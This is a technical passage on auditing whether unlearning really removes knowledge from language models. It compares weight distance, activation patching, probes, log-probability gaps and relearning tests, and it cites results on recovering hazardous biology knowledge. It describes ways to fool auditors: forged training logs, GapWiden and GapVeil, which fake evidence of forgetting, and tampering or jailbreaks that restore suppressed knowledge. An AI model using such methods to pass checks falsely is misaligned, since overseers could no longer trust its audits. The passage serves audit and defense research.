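Both measures compress millions or billions of differences into a summary. Parameter restoration tries to find out which of the differences matter. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with two open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Its starting suspicion was that unlearning by fine-tuning only seems to succeed in behavioural tests. The procedure has three steps:

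1. Choose one group of components in the unlearned model.
2. Overwrite their parameters with the original checkpoint's values and leave the rest alone.
3. Test the model on the forgotten concept again, and score how much of the knowledge has come back.

Repeating this for different groups locates the change that blocks the knowledge. The same study also copied activations between models, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* later built a metric on that approach.

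Recovery is easy to misread because the copied parameters come from a model that has the knowledge. Copying all of them would bring the answers back in full, regardless of what unlearning did. Suppose restoring 1% of the parameters lifts the biology score from 27% to 60% (illustrative figures). This suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the other 99%, but the developer can reply that it was in the 1% the auditor just put back. That reply is harder to defend if restoring a second, non-overlapping 1% has the same effect. Restoring randomly chosen sets of the same size would also help by showing how much recovery comes from copying alone.

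An outside attacker can't do any of this without access to the original model's parameters. Restoration can therefore help the auditor understand what unlearning did, but it doesn't measure how easily such an attacker could undo it.

### Distance without removal

Weight Distortion shows how easily a developer can move a model's weights far from the original. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to about 11 million parameters, which moves the model by roughly $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$ before any fine-tuning. The noise does not target the forget set. The method presumably worked in the experiment because noise damages everything and the fine-tuning afterwards repairs only what the retain set teaches. If so, the method works through damage and selective repair, and the distance is a by-product.

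Distance can also come without any damage. Consider an illustrative network with two internal units and four parameters:

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,u_1x)+a_2\max(0,u_2x)$$

With $(u_1,u_2,a_1,a_2)=(1,-1,1,-1)$, the output is $x$. Swapping the two units gives $(-1,1,-1,1)$. The output is still $x$, but each parameter has moved by 2, so the L2 distance is 4. Halfway between the two versions, every parameter is zero, and so is the output. By both measures the network has changed a lot, but it computes the same function and would relearn at the same speed. The units within each layer of a large network can be reordered in the same way.

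An auditor with both sets of weights could catch a simple reordering of units by matching them up before measuring the distance. Developers who know that auditors favour a large distance can also train for one, which is harder to catch. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with a fresh random set until they resemble those of an untrained network. This is an honest attempt to slow relearning, but it would produce a large distance whether or not it succeeded.

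A short distance is more informative, since a developer has little reason to fake it. The auditor still needs a baseline, because distance grows with the size of the model. The same noise on a model with 7 billion parameters would give a distance of about 1,670. One option is to fine-tune the original on harmless text for as many steps as the unlearning took and measure how far its weights move. If unlearning moved them no further, the auditor has good reason to suspect suppression, though *Distance Is Not Enough* warns against treating this as proof.

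### The same weights from different data

A more general objection concerns what weights can prove about the data behind them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that training with and without a given piece of data can lead to the same weights. Their argument rests on how training works. Each step computes an adjustment for every example in a small batch and applies the average:

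$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t;x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $b$ for the number of examples in the batch, $\nabla L(w_t;x_i)$ for the gradient, which is the direction in which example $x_i$'s loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size. The examples affect the weights only through their average gradient, so two different batches can produce almost the same step.

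Suppose a developer claims to have retrained a model without some example $x^*$. As proof, they offer a log of every checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one. A verifier reruns each step and accepts it if the result is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the logged checkpoint. The tolerance is needed because different hardware rounds differently. A dishonest developer can exploit it through what Thudi and colleagues call forging, which means taking the log of the original training run and replacing every batch that contains $x^*$ with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same update. Every step still passes and the weights are unchanged, but the log now describes training without $x^*$.

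Large batches make a close substitute easier to find, because averages over many examples cluster together. The chance that a random batch's step differs from the expected step by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the step from a single example, so doubling the batch size $b$ halves this limit. In a test on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers drew substitute batches at random and kept the best. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about $10^{-6}$. Even when they could draw on only 1,000 images in total, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They conclude that nobody can verify unlearning from the weights, and that an audit has to examine the procedure that produced them.

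An auditor who has the original checkpoint can detect the crudest version of this fraud. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) observes that forging of this kind leaves the weights unchanged, so a verifier can recognise it. An auditor comparing the two models would find an L2 distance of zero. The same paper designs a forging method that avoids this sign by using the forgotten examples' nearest neighbours in the retained data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery unless someone has engineered it. It also cites experiments in which forged batches typically left larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training, so a strict tolerance should expose many of them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) explains that cryptographic proof that the logged computation took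 place isn't enough by itself, because the trainer can still choose convenient batches. The audit would therefore also have to control how the developer draws them.

The objection is less serious for hazardous knowledge than it sounds. It concerns which examples a model learned from, while the auditor in the opening case wants to know whether the model can still help someone make a weapon. A forged log doesn't change the weights, so any relearning test gives the same result with or without it. Replacing one image of a digit is also far easier than finding harmless substitutes for all the virology in a model's training data, and if such substitutes did lead to the same weights, those weights would be just as dangerous. Forgeability does mean that a developer can't prove it retrained a model without certain documents by handing over the finished weights, even alongside the original checkpoint.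 It would have to open the training process to inspection.

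## Comparing activations and output probabilities

A difference between two sets of weights is hard to interpret, because the same distance can matter a great deal or, as when two units swap places, not at all. An auditor who has both models can instead run them on the same text and compare their activations or just their output probabilities.

A language model reads text as tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes on an updated list. These lists are the activations, and the model converts the last one into a probability for each possible next token. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the text, so an auditor can examine only those produced by questions about virology.

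### Moving activations between models

Activation patching tests whether one model's activations still contain something another model can use. It goes as follows:

1. Run the original checkpoint on a question followed by its correct answer, and note the probability it gives to each token of the answer.
2. Run the unlearned model on the same text and save its activations at one layer.
3. Run the original again, but overwrite its activations at that layer with the saved ones.
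4. Let the original's remaining layers finish, and note how far the probability of the correct answer has fallen.

If the answer's probability hardly falls when an auditor patches the unlearned model's activations into the original, those activations may still carry the answer. But the original's remaining layers also hold the knowledge and may have supplied the answer. The auditor can also patch the original's activations into the unlearned model and see whether the answer returns. If it does, it may have come from the original's activations, which is the same problem as with copied parameters.

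The Unlearning Depth Score, from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, deals with this by adding a third model, the retrained reference. It first patches the reference's activations into the original model, one layer at a time. Because the reference never learned the answer, the damage from patching a layer shows how much the original depends on knowledge at that layer. It then repeats the patching with the unlearned model's activations and compares the damage.

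Let $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ be the average fall in the log-probability of the answer's tokens after patching layer $l$ from the reference, and $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ the fall after patching it from the unlearned model. (Log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. A fall of 0.69 means that the probability has halved.) The score for one question is

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l},\qquad r_l=\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}\ \text{limited to the range 0 to 1.}$$

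The sums cover only layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ exceeds 0.05, and the model's score is the average over all questions. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are no more useful to the original model than the reference model's.

The paper works through one question whose answer is "historical fiction", using a model trained to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. At the first few layers even the reference's activations made almost no difference, so the score ignores those layers. The question scored 0.209 overall, so most of the knowledge was still usable. The logit lens, an older technique that skips the remaining layers and converts activations straight into next-token probabilities, gave 0.801 on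 the same question. Unlearning had changed the activations enough to prevent a direct reading, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

The researchers compared the score with 19 other measures, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. The first column below gives each measure's AUC on control models like those of Dorna and colleagues. The second shows how stable each measure's readings on unlearned models were after quantization and after brief retraining on the forget set, where 1 is best.

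| Measure | What it examines | Separation (AUC) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Whether the original can use the activations | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Truth Ratio | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| Logit lens | Direct reading of the activations | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Fisher information | How sensitive the loss is to each weight | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| CKA | Overall similarity of the activations | 0.648 | 0.026 |

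The score also tracks partial knowledge. Models that had seen half of the forget set scored between 0.455 and 0.496 at three model sizes.

High stability means only that the score itself moved little, or moved about as much as it did for the reference. According to the paper, a single pass of retraining quickly brought back the models' answers without much change in what the score measures. An auditor worried about misuse cares whether those answers come back, so a good score can't replace a relearning test.

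The cut-off that best separated the two groups of control models was 0.77. Only two of eight unlearning methods reached it, even in their best versions. RMU, at 0.667, and NPO, at 0.619, were among the six that fell short. An average score can also hide large differences between question types. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on every other type.

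The method may not transfer easily to a real audit. In these experiments the reference and the original are both fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, so their activations are structured in much the same way. Two models trained separately from scratch may not share that structure, and then the original couldn't use the reference's activations on any subject. An unlearning method that scrambles activations could also make them unusable to the original, which would produce a high score even if further training could easily restore the knowledge. Because the score is capped at 1, this kind of excess doesn't show up in it, as the paper acknowledges. Patching on harmless questions as well would be a sensible precaution. If the original loses those answers too, a high score on the hazardous ones means very little.

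Most auditors won't have a retrained reference. They can still run the second half of the procedure with the original and the unlearned model, and across 150 unlearned models this shorter version gave almost the same ranking as the full procedure (a rank correlation of 0.994). That helps a developer choose between methods, but an auditor judging a single model needs to know how large a fall is enough, and only the reference provides that. A deliberately suppressed copy of the original would at least mark the low end of the scale. If the audited model's activations do no more damage than the copy's, the knowledge is probably still there.

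### What activations reveal about the forget set

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also compared the two models' activations, but in a different way. They measured how well one can tell from the activations whether a piece of text came from the forget set. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that makes this prediction using only the activations.

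They then split the information about membership in two. *Unlearned* knowledge is information that the original's activations contain and the unlearned model's do not. *Residual* knowledge is information that both contain. With $Y$ for membership and $B$ for the original's activations,

$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unlearned}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

where $I(Y;B)$ is the information about $Y$ in $B$, measured in bits. A yes/no fact carries at most one bit. To estimate the residual part, the researchers trained the two probes together and required them to agree with each other.

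The original model's probe gave a 95% probability that a TOFU question about one invented author's popular book came from the forget set. The unlearned model's probe gave 17%, so unlearning had removed most of the trace. For a question about another author's writing style, the probabilities were 92% and 85%, so the trace was still there.

Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on models from three families. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

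| Residual knowledge, in bits | Llama (8B) | Gemma (9B) | Qwen (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retrained reference | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The values for the retrained reference were near zero, as they should be for a negative control. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of attacks that fine-tune the model, at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference test.

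However, the individual numbers look unreliable. By definition, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every method, because that total depends only on the original model. On Llama, the published values add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent (0.22 and 0.41) and 0.89 bits for RMU (0.81 and 0.08). This 0.26-bit difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring methods. The ranking is the same in all three model families, so it is more reliable than any single value.

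RMU's 0.08 bits is therefore weak grounds for clearing a model. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high value is a warning, but the true value could be well above a low estimate. RMU also fell short of the cut-off on the Unlearning Depth Score, though that test used a smaller Llama model. Models treated with RMU also tend to relearn quickly.

The audit also measures whether text was in the training data rather than what the model knows, which matters more for hazardous material than for TOFU. TOFU's forget and retain sets both consist of questions about invented authors, so a probe can hardly separate them unless the model has learned about the particular people. But a probe on any competent model's activations could separate Li and colleagues' biology papers from their Wikipedia text by subject, even if the model had never read about bioweapons. An auditor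 would have to pick two sets on the same subject, such as hazardous papers that were in the training data and similar ones that weren't.

### How similar the activations are overall

A cruder comparison measures the overall similarity of the two models' activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. It gives 1 if the patterns of similarity match and 0 if they have nothing in common. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied CKA and related measures to original, unlearned and relearned versions of several models.

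CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer after a single round of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open model, and again after relearning. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had never lost the information. They may well be right, but the unlearning in this experiment was mild. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, so no developer would have claimed that this model had lost the material.

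Their experiments with 100 unlearning requests in a row are more informative, because accuracy collapsed. They measured how far the activations moved along the original model's two main directions of variation, averaged over layers. At a moderate learning rate, forget-set accuracy fell to 9.1% and this distance was 11.5. At a high learning rate, accuracy fell to almost zero and the distance was 133. Both models appeared to have forgotten everything, but after fine-tuning on the forget set, the first recovered to 80.0% accuracy and the second to only 2.1%. The distance, unlike accuracy, had distinguished the two models before any relearning took place.

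But the second model's accuracy on the retain set was 1.8% even after relearning, so the large distance was a sign of general damage. A method that updates only influential weights came closest to lasting, selective forgetting. Forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8% and recovered to just 31.5% after relearning, while retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. The activations had moved about three times as far on forget-set text as on retain-set text. However, that relearning run used unrelated text, and in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

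Activation similarity should therefore count for about as much as the L2 distance between weights. Activations that have barely changed are a reason to suspect suppression, but a large change proves little. CKA's poor result in the table of measures is consistent with this, although that result came from comparing unlearned models with the retrained reference instead of the original.

Xu and colleagues also explain how a model can seem to forget while its activations stay the same. Small changes to the weights, especially in the last layers, can greatly shift the output probabilities without disturbing earlier layers. The simplest comparison uses only the output probabilities.

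### The log-probability gap

To calculate the gap, the auditor gives both models a question and its correct answer and records the probability that each model assigns to every token of the answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to question $x$,

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_o(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $p_o$ is the original's probability, $p_u$ is the unlearned model's, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_t$. Here is an illustrative answer of three tokens:

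| Token | Original | Unlearned | Ratio | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.69 |

The average difference is 1.69, so the original model assigns a typical token of this answer about 5.4 times the probability that the unlearned model does. The calculation doesn't require activations or weights, so a developer could supply the probabilities without sharing either model.

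Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, used the gap to compute an audit score. They calculated the gap for every answer in the forget and retain sets, then measured how well it separated the two sets. The score is again an AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen forget answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retain answer. They treated any score below 0.95 as a failure.

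The paper tests eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and on MUSE's news and books data. Three methods stood out as failures on TOFU: plain gradient ascent, CEU (which trains the model away from the correct next token) and SatImp (which gives some tokens more weight than others during unlearning). The full results are less clear-cut. The table compares these three methods with three others on TOFU's largest forget set. DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know".

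| Method | TOFU, 1B | TOFU, 3B | TOFU, 8B | MUSE news | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.681 | 0.574 |
| CEU | 0.536 | 0.695 | 0.797 | 0.597 | 0.646 |
| SatImp | 0.776 | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DPO | 0.761 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.658 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.529 |
| NPO | 0.974 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

SatImp failed on the two smaller models and passed everywhere else, while RMU passed everywhere except on books. Seven of the eleven methods failed on each half of MUSE. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers calculated four versions of the gap and reported whichever worked best for each method, model size and forget set. The choice of version can matter a lot, since one method scored 1.0 on three versions and 0.0 on the fourth.

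A low score shows that unlearning either removed too little or removed content indiscriminately, and both are useful for an auditor to know. When CEU unlearned a medium-sized forget set from the 8-billion-parameter model, the model still produced about 98% of the content it was meant to forget, so there was hardly any gap to find. With the largest forget set, the model lost 91% of that content but also 89% of the content it was supposed to keep, so the gap was wide for both and separated them poorly.

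### What a wide gap proves

A high score is much less informative, as the rest of the same paper demonstrates. Its first technique, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model to have a wide gap. The forget-set part of the loss is

$$\max(0,\;6-G(x,y))$$

which is positive until the gap reaches 6, the point at which the original finds a typical token about 400 times as likely as the unlearned model does. A second part penalises any gap on the retain set. The training therefore optimises the same quantity that the audit measures, and it works. CEU's score on the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.797 to 1.000. Nothing in this loss requires the knowledge to leave the weights. Making the correct answer improbable is what suppression does.

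The second technique, GapVeil, determines what users see:

1. The original checkpoint drafts an answer.
2. Both models score the draft. If the gap is below a threshold, the user gets the draft.
3. If the gap is above the threshold, the system bans the content words of that draft, and the original writes another.
4. After three redrafts, the system gives up and sends the draft with the smallest gap.

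The unlearned model only detects answers that the original model shouldn't give. The original, which retains all its knowledge, still generates the answers to the public's questions. Such a system can have a perfect audit score, but it can also let a fact through in different words. When asked whether a fictional author's books had educational uses, the original replied that several health science courses used them as key resources. The filtered answer was that institutions around the world used them as textbooks.

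In Bayes' rule, the gap's detection rate $d$ is close to zero for knowledge that training has suppressed in this way. If models that have lost the knowledge also pass, a pass barely changes the auditor's estimate.

An auditor can still use the gap between the two checkpoints as a quick first check. A narrow gap on hazardous answers directly contradicts the developer's claim. If the gap is wide, the auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model to widen it, and recalculate it on hazardous questions the developer has never seen. The auditor also has to find out which model answers users, since comparing two checkpoints can't show that. If users get answers from the original model behind a filter, the developer has restricted access to the hazardous knowledge but hasn't removed it from the system.

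Tiwary and colleagues were trying to solve a different problem. A person who asks a company to delete their data usually has only the company's word that it did. The company has the models from before and after unlearning, so it can calculate the gap for that person's records and show that the new model treats them differently from the data it kept. GapVeil is meant to protect the same person, because a model that behaves oddly when someone mentions them reveals that they asked for deletion. Someone who mainly fears that a chatbot will repeat their address may want little more than a filter that reliably stops it.

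Even so, the person has to trust the company to calculate the gap honestly, and the company keeps using a model trained on that person's data. The researchers conclude that developers can build evidence of deletion into a model, but developers can do this whether or not they have deleted anything.

The design also depends on nobody else obtaining the weights. The researchers warn that someone with either model's weights could in theory exploit the engineered gap to extract the data people had asked to delete, and they advise against using the technique as it stands on openly released models. The risk is more direct for hazardous knowledge, because the original checkpoint has to stay on a live server and anyone who steals it gets a model with no filter.

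## Comparing how fast each model relearns

A developer can train a model to show a wide gap in output probabilities, and an activation audit covers only the model's current weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can train them further. In a relearning test, the auditor does the same by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a fixed amount of data for a fixed number of steps, then measures how much of the targeted knowledge has returned.

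The auditor can report either the score a model regains within a fixed budget or the budget it needs to reach a fixed score. The illustrative learning curves below show biology scores for three models that receive the same fine-tuning. The ignorant model in the last column never learned the material and could be a retrained reference or a similar model.

| Fine-tuning steps | Original checkpoint | Unlearned model | Ignorant model |
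|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| 100 | 65% | 58% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 63% | 45% |

The unlearned model reached 45% after ten steps and 58% after 100. The ignorant model took 1,000 steps to reach 45%. A difference this large suggests that unlearning left much of the knowledge in the weights.

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on data that included the forget set and counted the training iterations each model needed to relearn it, which they called the re-learn time. A successful method should produce a model that takes about as long to relearn the set as one retrained without it, so no fixed number of iterations counted as a pass. They also plotted the original model to show the result of no forgetting. Among their measures, they considered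 this one particularly hard for an unlearning method to withstand, because it exploits full knowledge of the weights.

### What each reference contributes

The auditor uses the original checkpoint to set the target score and to measure how much fine-tuning raises scores merely by improving the format of answers, such as by teaching a model to reply with a single letter. The auditor fine-tunes the original in the same way, on text that doesn't contain the answers. If its score rises from 65% to 70%, for example, format accounts for about five points and the target should be 70%.

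In the table, the original starts at the 45% target and needs no steps to reach it, so it can't help an auditor decide whether ten steps is fast. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with relearning time. Without that baseline, which only an ignorant model can provide, the number of steps doesn't show whether information is hidden or gone.

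With both references, the auditor can calculate the recovered share:

$$R=\frac{s_u-s_i}{s_o-s_i}$$

Here $s_u$ is the unlearned model's score after fine-tuning, $s_i$ is the ignorant model's score after the same fine-tuning, and $s_o$ is the target set by the original. A share of 0 means that the unlearned weights gave no head start, and 100% means that everything came back. At 100 steps in the table,

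$$R=\frac{58-35}{65-35}=\frac{23}{30}\approx 77\%.$$

Deeb and Roger's simpler measure divides the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. With the same illustrative figures, this gives 58/65, or 89%. But the ignorant model would get 35/65, or 54%, although it had nothing to recover. Their percentages therefore overstate recovery whenever an ignorant model can score well above zero, as it always can on multiple-choice questions.

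The recovered share is less precise than it looks because it combines the errors of three scores. If those errors are independent, the 77% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on a test of 1,273 questions. With 314 questions, the number Deeb and Roger used for each result, the margin would be about 23 points.

The share also depends on the budget. In the table it is 44% after ten steps, 77% after 100 and 90% after 1,000. With a large enough budget, the ignorant model would learn the material from the fine-tuning text and catch up with the other two, so the comparison would no longer show a difference. An auditor who chose the budget after seeing the curves could make the same model look much better or worse, so the auditor and the developer should agree on the budget beforehand.

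### Fine-tuning that doesn't supply the answers

A rise in score is easiest to interpret when the fine-tuning data contains nothing about the forgotten material. Siddiqui and colleagues ran such a test on image classifiers that had unlearned unusual pictures. After fine-tuning on only the retained pictures, several unlearned models went from about 50% accuracy on the forgotten pictures to nearly 100%, while the retrained reference stayed near 50%. The extra accuracy must therefore have come from information still in the unlearned models' weights. As the comparison of weights showed, the models that recovered most were generally those whose weights had changed least from the original.

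The ignorant model's score can also rise if the fine-tuning data resembles the test. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten airplanes to the fine-tuning data, the retrained reference improved slightly on the other forgotten airplanes. It did not improve in a version with forgotten pictures from every class. When they replaced the harmless data, the retain set, with pictures the models had never trained on, the unlearned models recovered somewhat less. An auditor who fine-tunes on general text instead of the developer's own training data could therefore underestimate how much an unlearned model would recover.

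On ordinary pictures, a retrained reference scores about as high as the original. The denominator of the recovered share is the difference between those two scores, so it is close to zero and the share is uninformative. The same problem arises with exam questions on hazardous biology if a model can answer them from general biology. The auditor needs questions on which the original clearly differs from a model never trained on the hazardous material.

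Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts and tested the model on others. A toy model shows why this can work (all its numbers are illustrative). Suppose that the model's answer to question $i$ is $g f_i$, where $f_i$ stores one fact and $g$ is a weight that all the facts share. With $g=1$ and $(f_1,f_2,f_3)=(5,2,7)$, the three answers are 5, 2 and 7. Suppression might set $g$ to 0, which turns every answer into 0 but leaves the facts in place. Someone then trains the model on the first fact alone, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(gf_1-5)^2$. The gradients are

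$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}=(gf_1-5)f_1=-25,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_1}=(gf_1-5)g=0.$$

The first training step therefore changes only $g$. With a step size of 0.04, $g$ returns to 1 and all three answers come back, although the model trained on only one of them. Removing the facts would instead set every $f_i$ to 0 and leave $g$ at 1. Training on the first fact would then restore $f_1$ but leave the other two answers at 0.

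Deeb and Roger ran this test on Llama 3 8B. They divided each set of forgotten facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of different historical events. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, in versions that removed little of the model's other knowledge. On facts the model had learned during its main training, including a filtered version of the WMDP questions, fine-tuning brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's. On the historical dates, much of the forgotten knowledge came back even after an RMU run so strong that accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%.

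For one dataset, they invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned Llama 3 on this information before trying to remove it. A copy of Llama 3 that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same relearning test, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers both had recovery rates below 35% on this dataset, while RMU's rate was high.

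Those two methods may have done better than the rates suggest. In a related experiment, Deeb and Roger's model knew 98% of the birthdays before unlearning. If that held here, the ignorant copy's 31.2% would count as 32% recovery on their measure, and a recovery rate of 35% would mean a recovered share of only about 5%. But this success doesn't carry over to virology. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove, and they advise testing on knowledge from the main training run. The same caution applies to results on TOFU's invented authors.

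They also built a positive control for the relearning test. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. The first half hadn't changed, so the knowledge must still have been there. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning and recovered to 83% after the relearning test, so the test detected this kind of suppression.

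The test could miss other kinds of hiding. If the toy model had a separate $g_i$ for each fact, training on the first fact would restore only the first answer, just as it would if the facts had been removed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test would probably fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

### Recovery of hazardous biology knowledge

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, covering eight methods of unlearning hazardous biology. It tested five attacks that change only the prompt and six tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for four of the unlearning methods. ELM stands for Erasure of Language Memory. TAR, or Tampering Attack Resistance, trains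 a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Estimated recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 70% | 75% | 71% | Not applicable |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 100% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 80–89% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 44–70% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | Below 0 to 24% |

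The last column is calculated from Che and colleagues' scores. They had no ignorant model, so the calculation uses two guesses at what such a model would have scored after tampering: 25%, which is chance, and 46%, which comes from always choosing the longest option. For ELM, both guesses give the same result, because the model returned to the original's score. For RMU, a substantial part of the knowledge came back even under the 46% guess, which favours the developer. TAR's score of 36% could be partial recovery or just better guessing, and we can't tell which without an ignorant model for comparison. TAR's apparent strength also came with much worse writing. The model scored 0.12 on a test of written conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original, and often struggled to write fluently.

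Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, which is evidence that the unlearned models' large gains didn't come from better answer formatting. The fine-tuning attacks also used no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. A model without virology knowledge is unlikely to learn much of it from so little training.

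However, the tampering column gives the score from whichever attack worked best on each model. Picking the best of several attempts tends to raise a score even if the attacks recover nothing, so a real audit would need to make as many attempts on an ignorant model as on the unlearned one.

Che and colleagues' results are also relevant to models that the public can only query. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute tried its own unpublished prompt attacks, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 models. A relearning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a skilled user might extract through prompts, although it can overstate the danger from someone who will never have the weights.

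The models from O'Brien and colleagues include both references. Their unfiltered model serves as the original checkpoint, and their model trained on filtered data serves as the ignorant one. The unlearned model is the unfiltered model after circuit breaking. All three have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats and averaged the results of four runs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training. This supports treating the rapid recovery in Che and colleagues' experiments as a sign of retained knowledge.

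Even so, the filtered models' scores sometimes rose for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They made a second test of 1,076 questions on which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. Attacks on the activations were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test, but not on the second test. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

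A failed attempt to strengthen the filtered models led to the same suspicion. The researchers also trained the models on documents with deliberately false information about biological threats, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. Scores on the hazard questions often went up instead. The false documents can hardly have taught them correct facts, but may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. Guessing the ignorant model's score, as with the 25% and 46% used above, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it after exactly the same fine-tuning.

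An auditor of another company's system couldn't use these models as references, but could use them to check the developer's unlearning method. The auditor would apply the developer's procedure to the unfiltered model, fine-tune both the resulting model and the filtered model, and calculate the recovered share. A high share would be a strong warning about the method, but a low share would be weaker evidence that it works, because the procedure might work differently on a larger model.

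### Why RMU can pass an activation audit

In Goel and colleagues' audit of activations, RMU left the least residual knowledge, with 0.08 bits in one model. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering raised an RMU model's score from 26% to 57%. These results can both be correct, because the audit measured residual knowledge before tampering and the 57% score was measured after it.

Goel and colleagues' probe read the model's activations after RMU, which scrambles those activations. The weights that would use clean activations to produce an answer may hardly have changed. In the toy model, RMU is like setting $g$ to 0. A probe that reads the product $gf_i$ finds zero for every fact, even though all the $f_i$ are intact and a little training on one fact restores $g$. Deeb and Roger also note that probes on RMU models get low accuracy, although people can still extract the knowledge with jailbreaks,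 which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

The two studies also tested different material, invented authors in Goel et al. and biology in Che et al. That probably isn't the main reason they disagree, because RMU had a high recovery rate on Deeb and Roger's dataset of birthdays, which are invented facts much like TOFU's.

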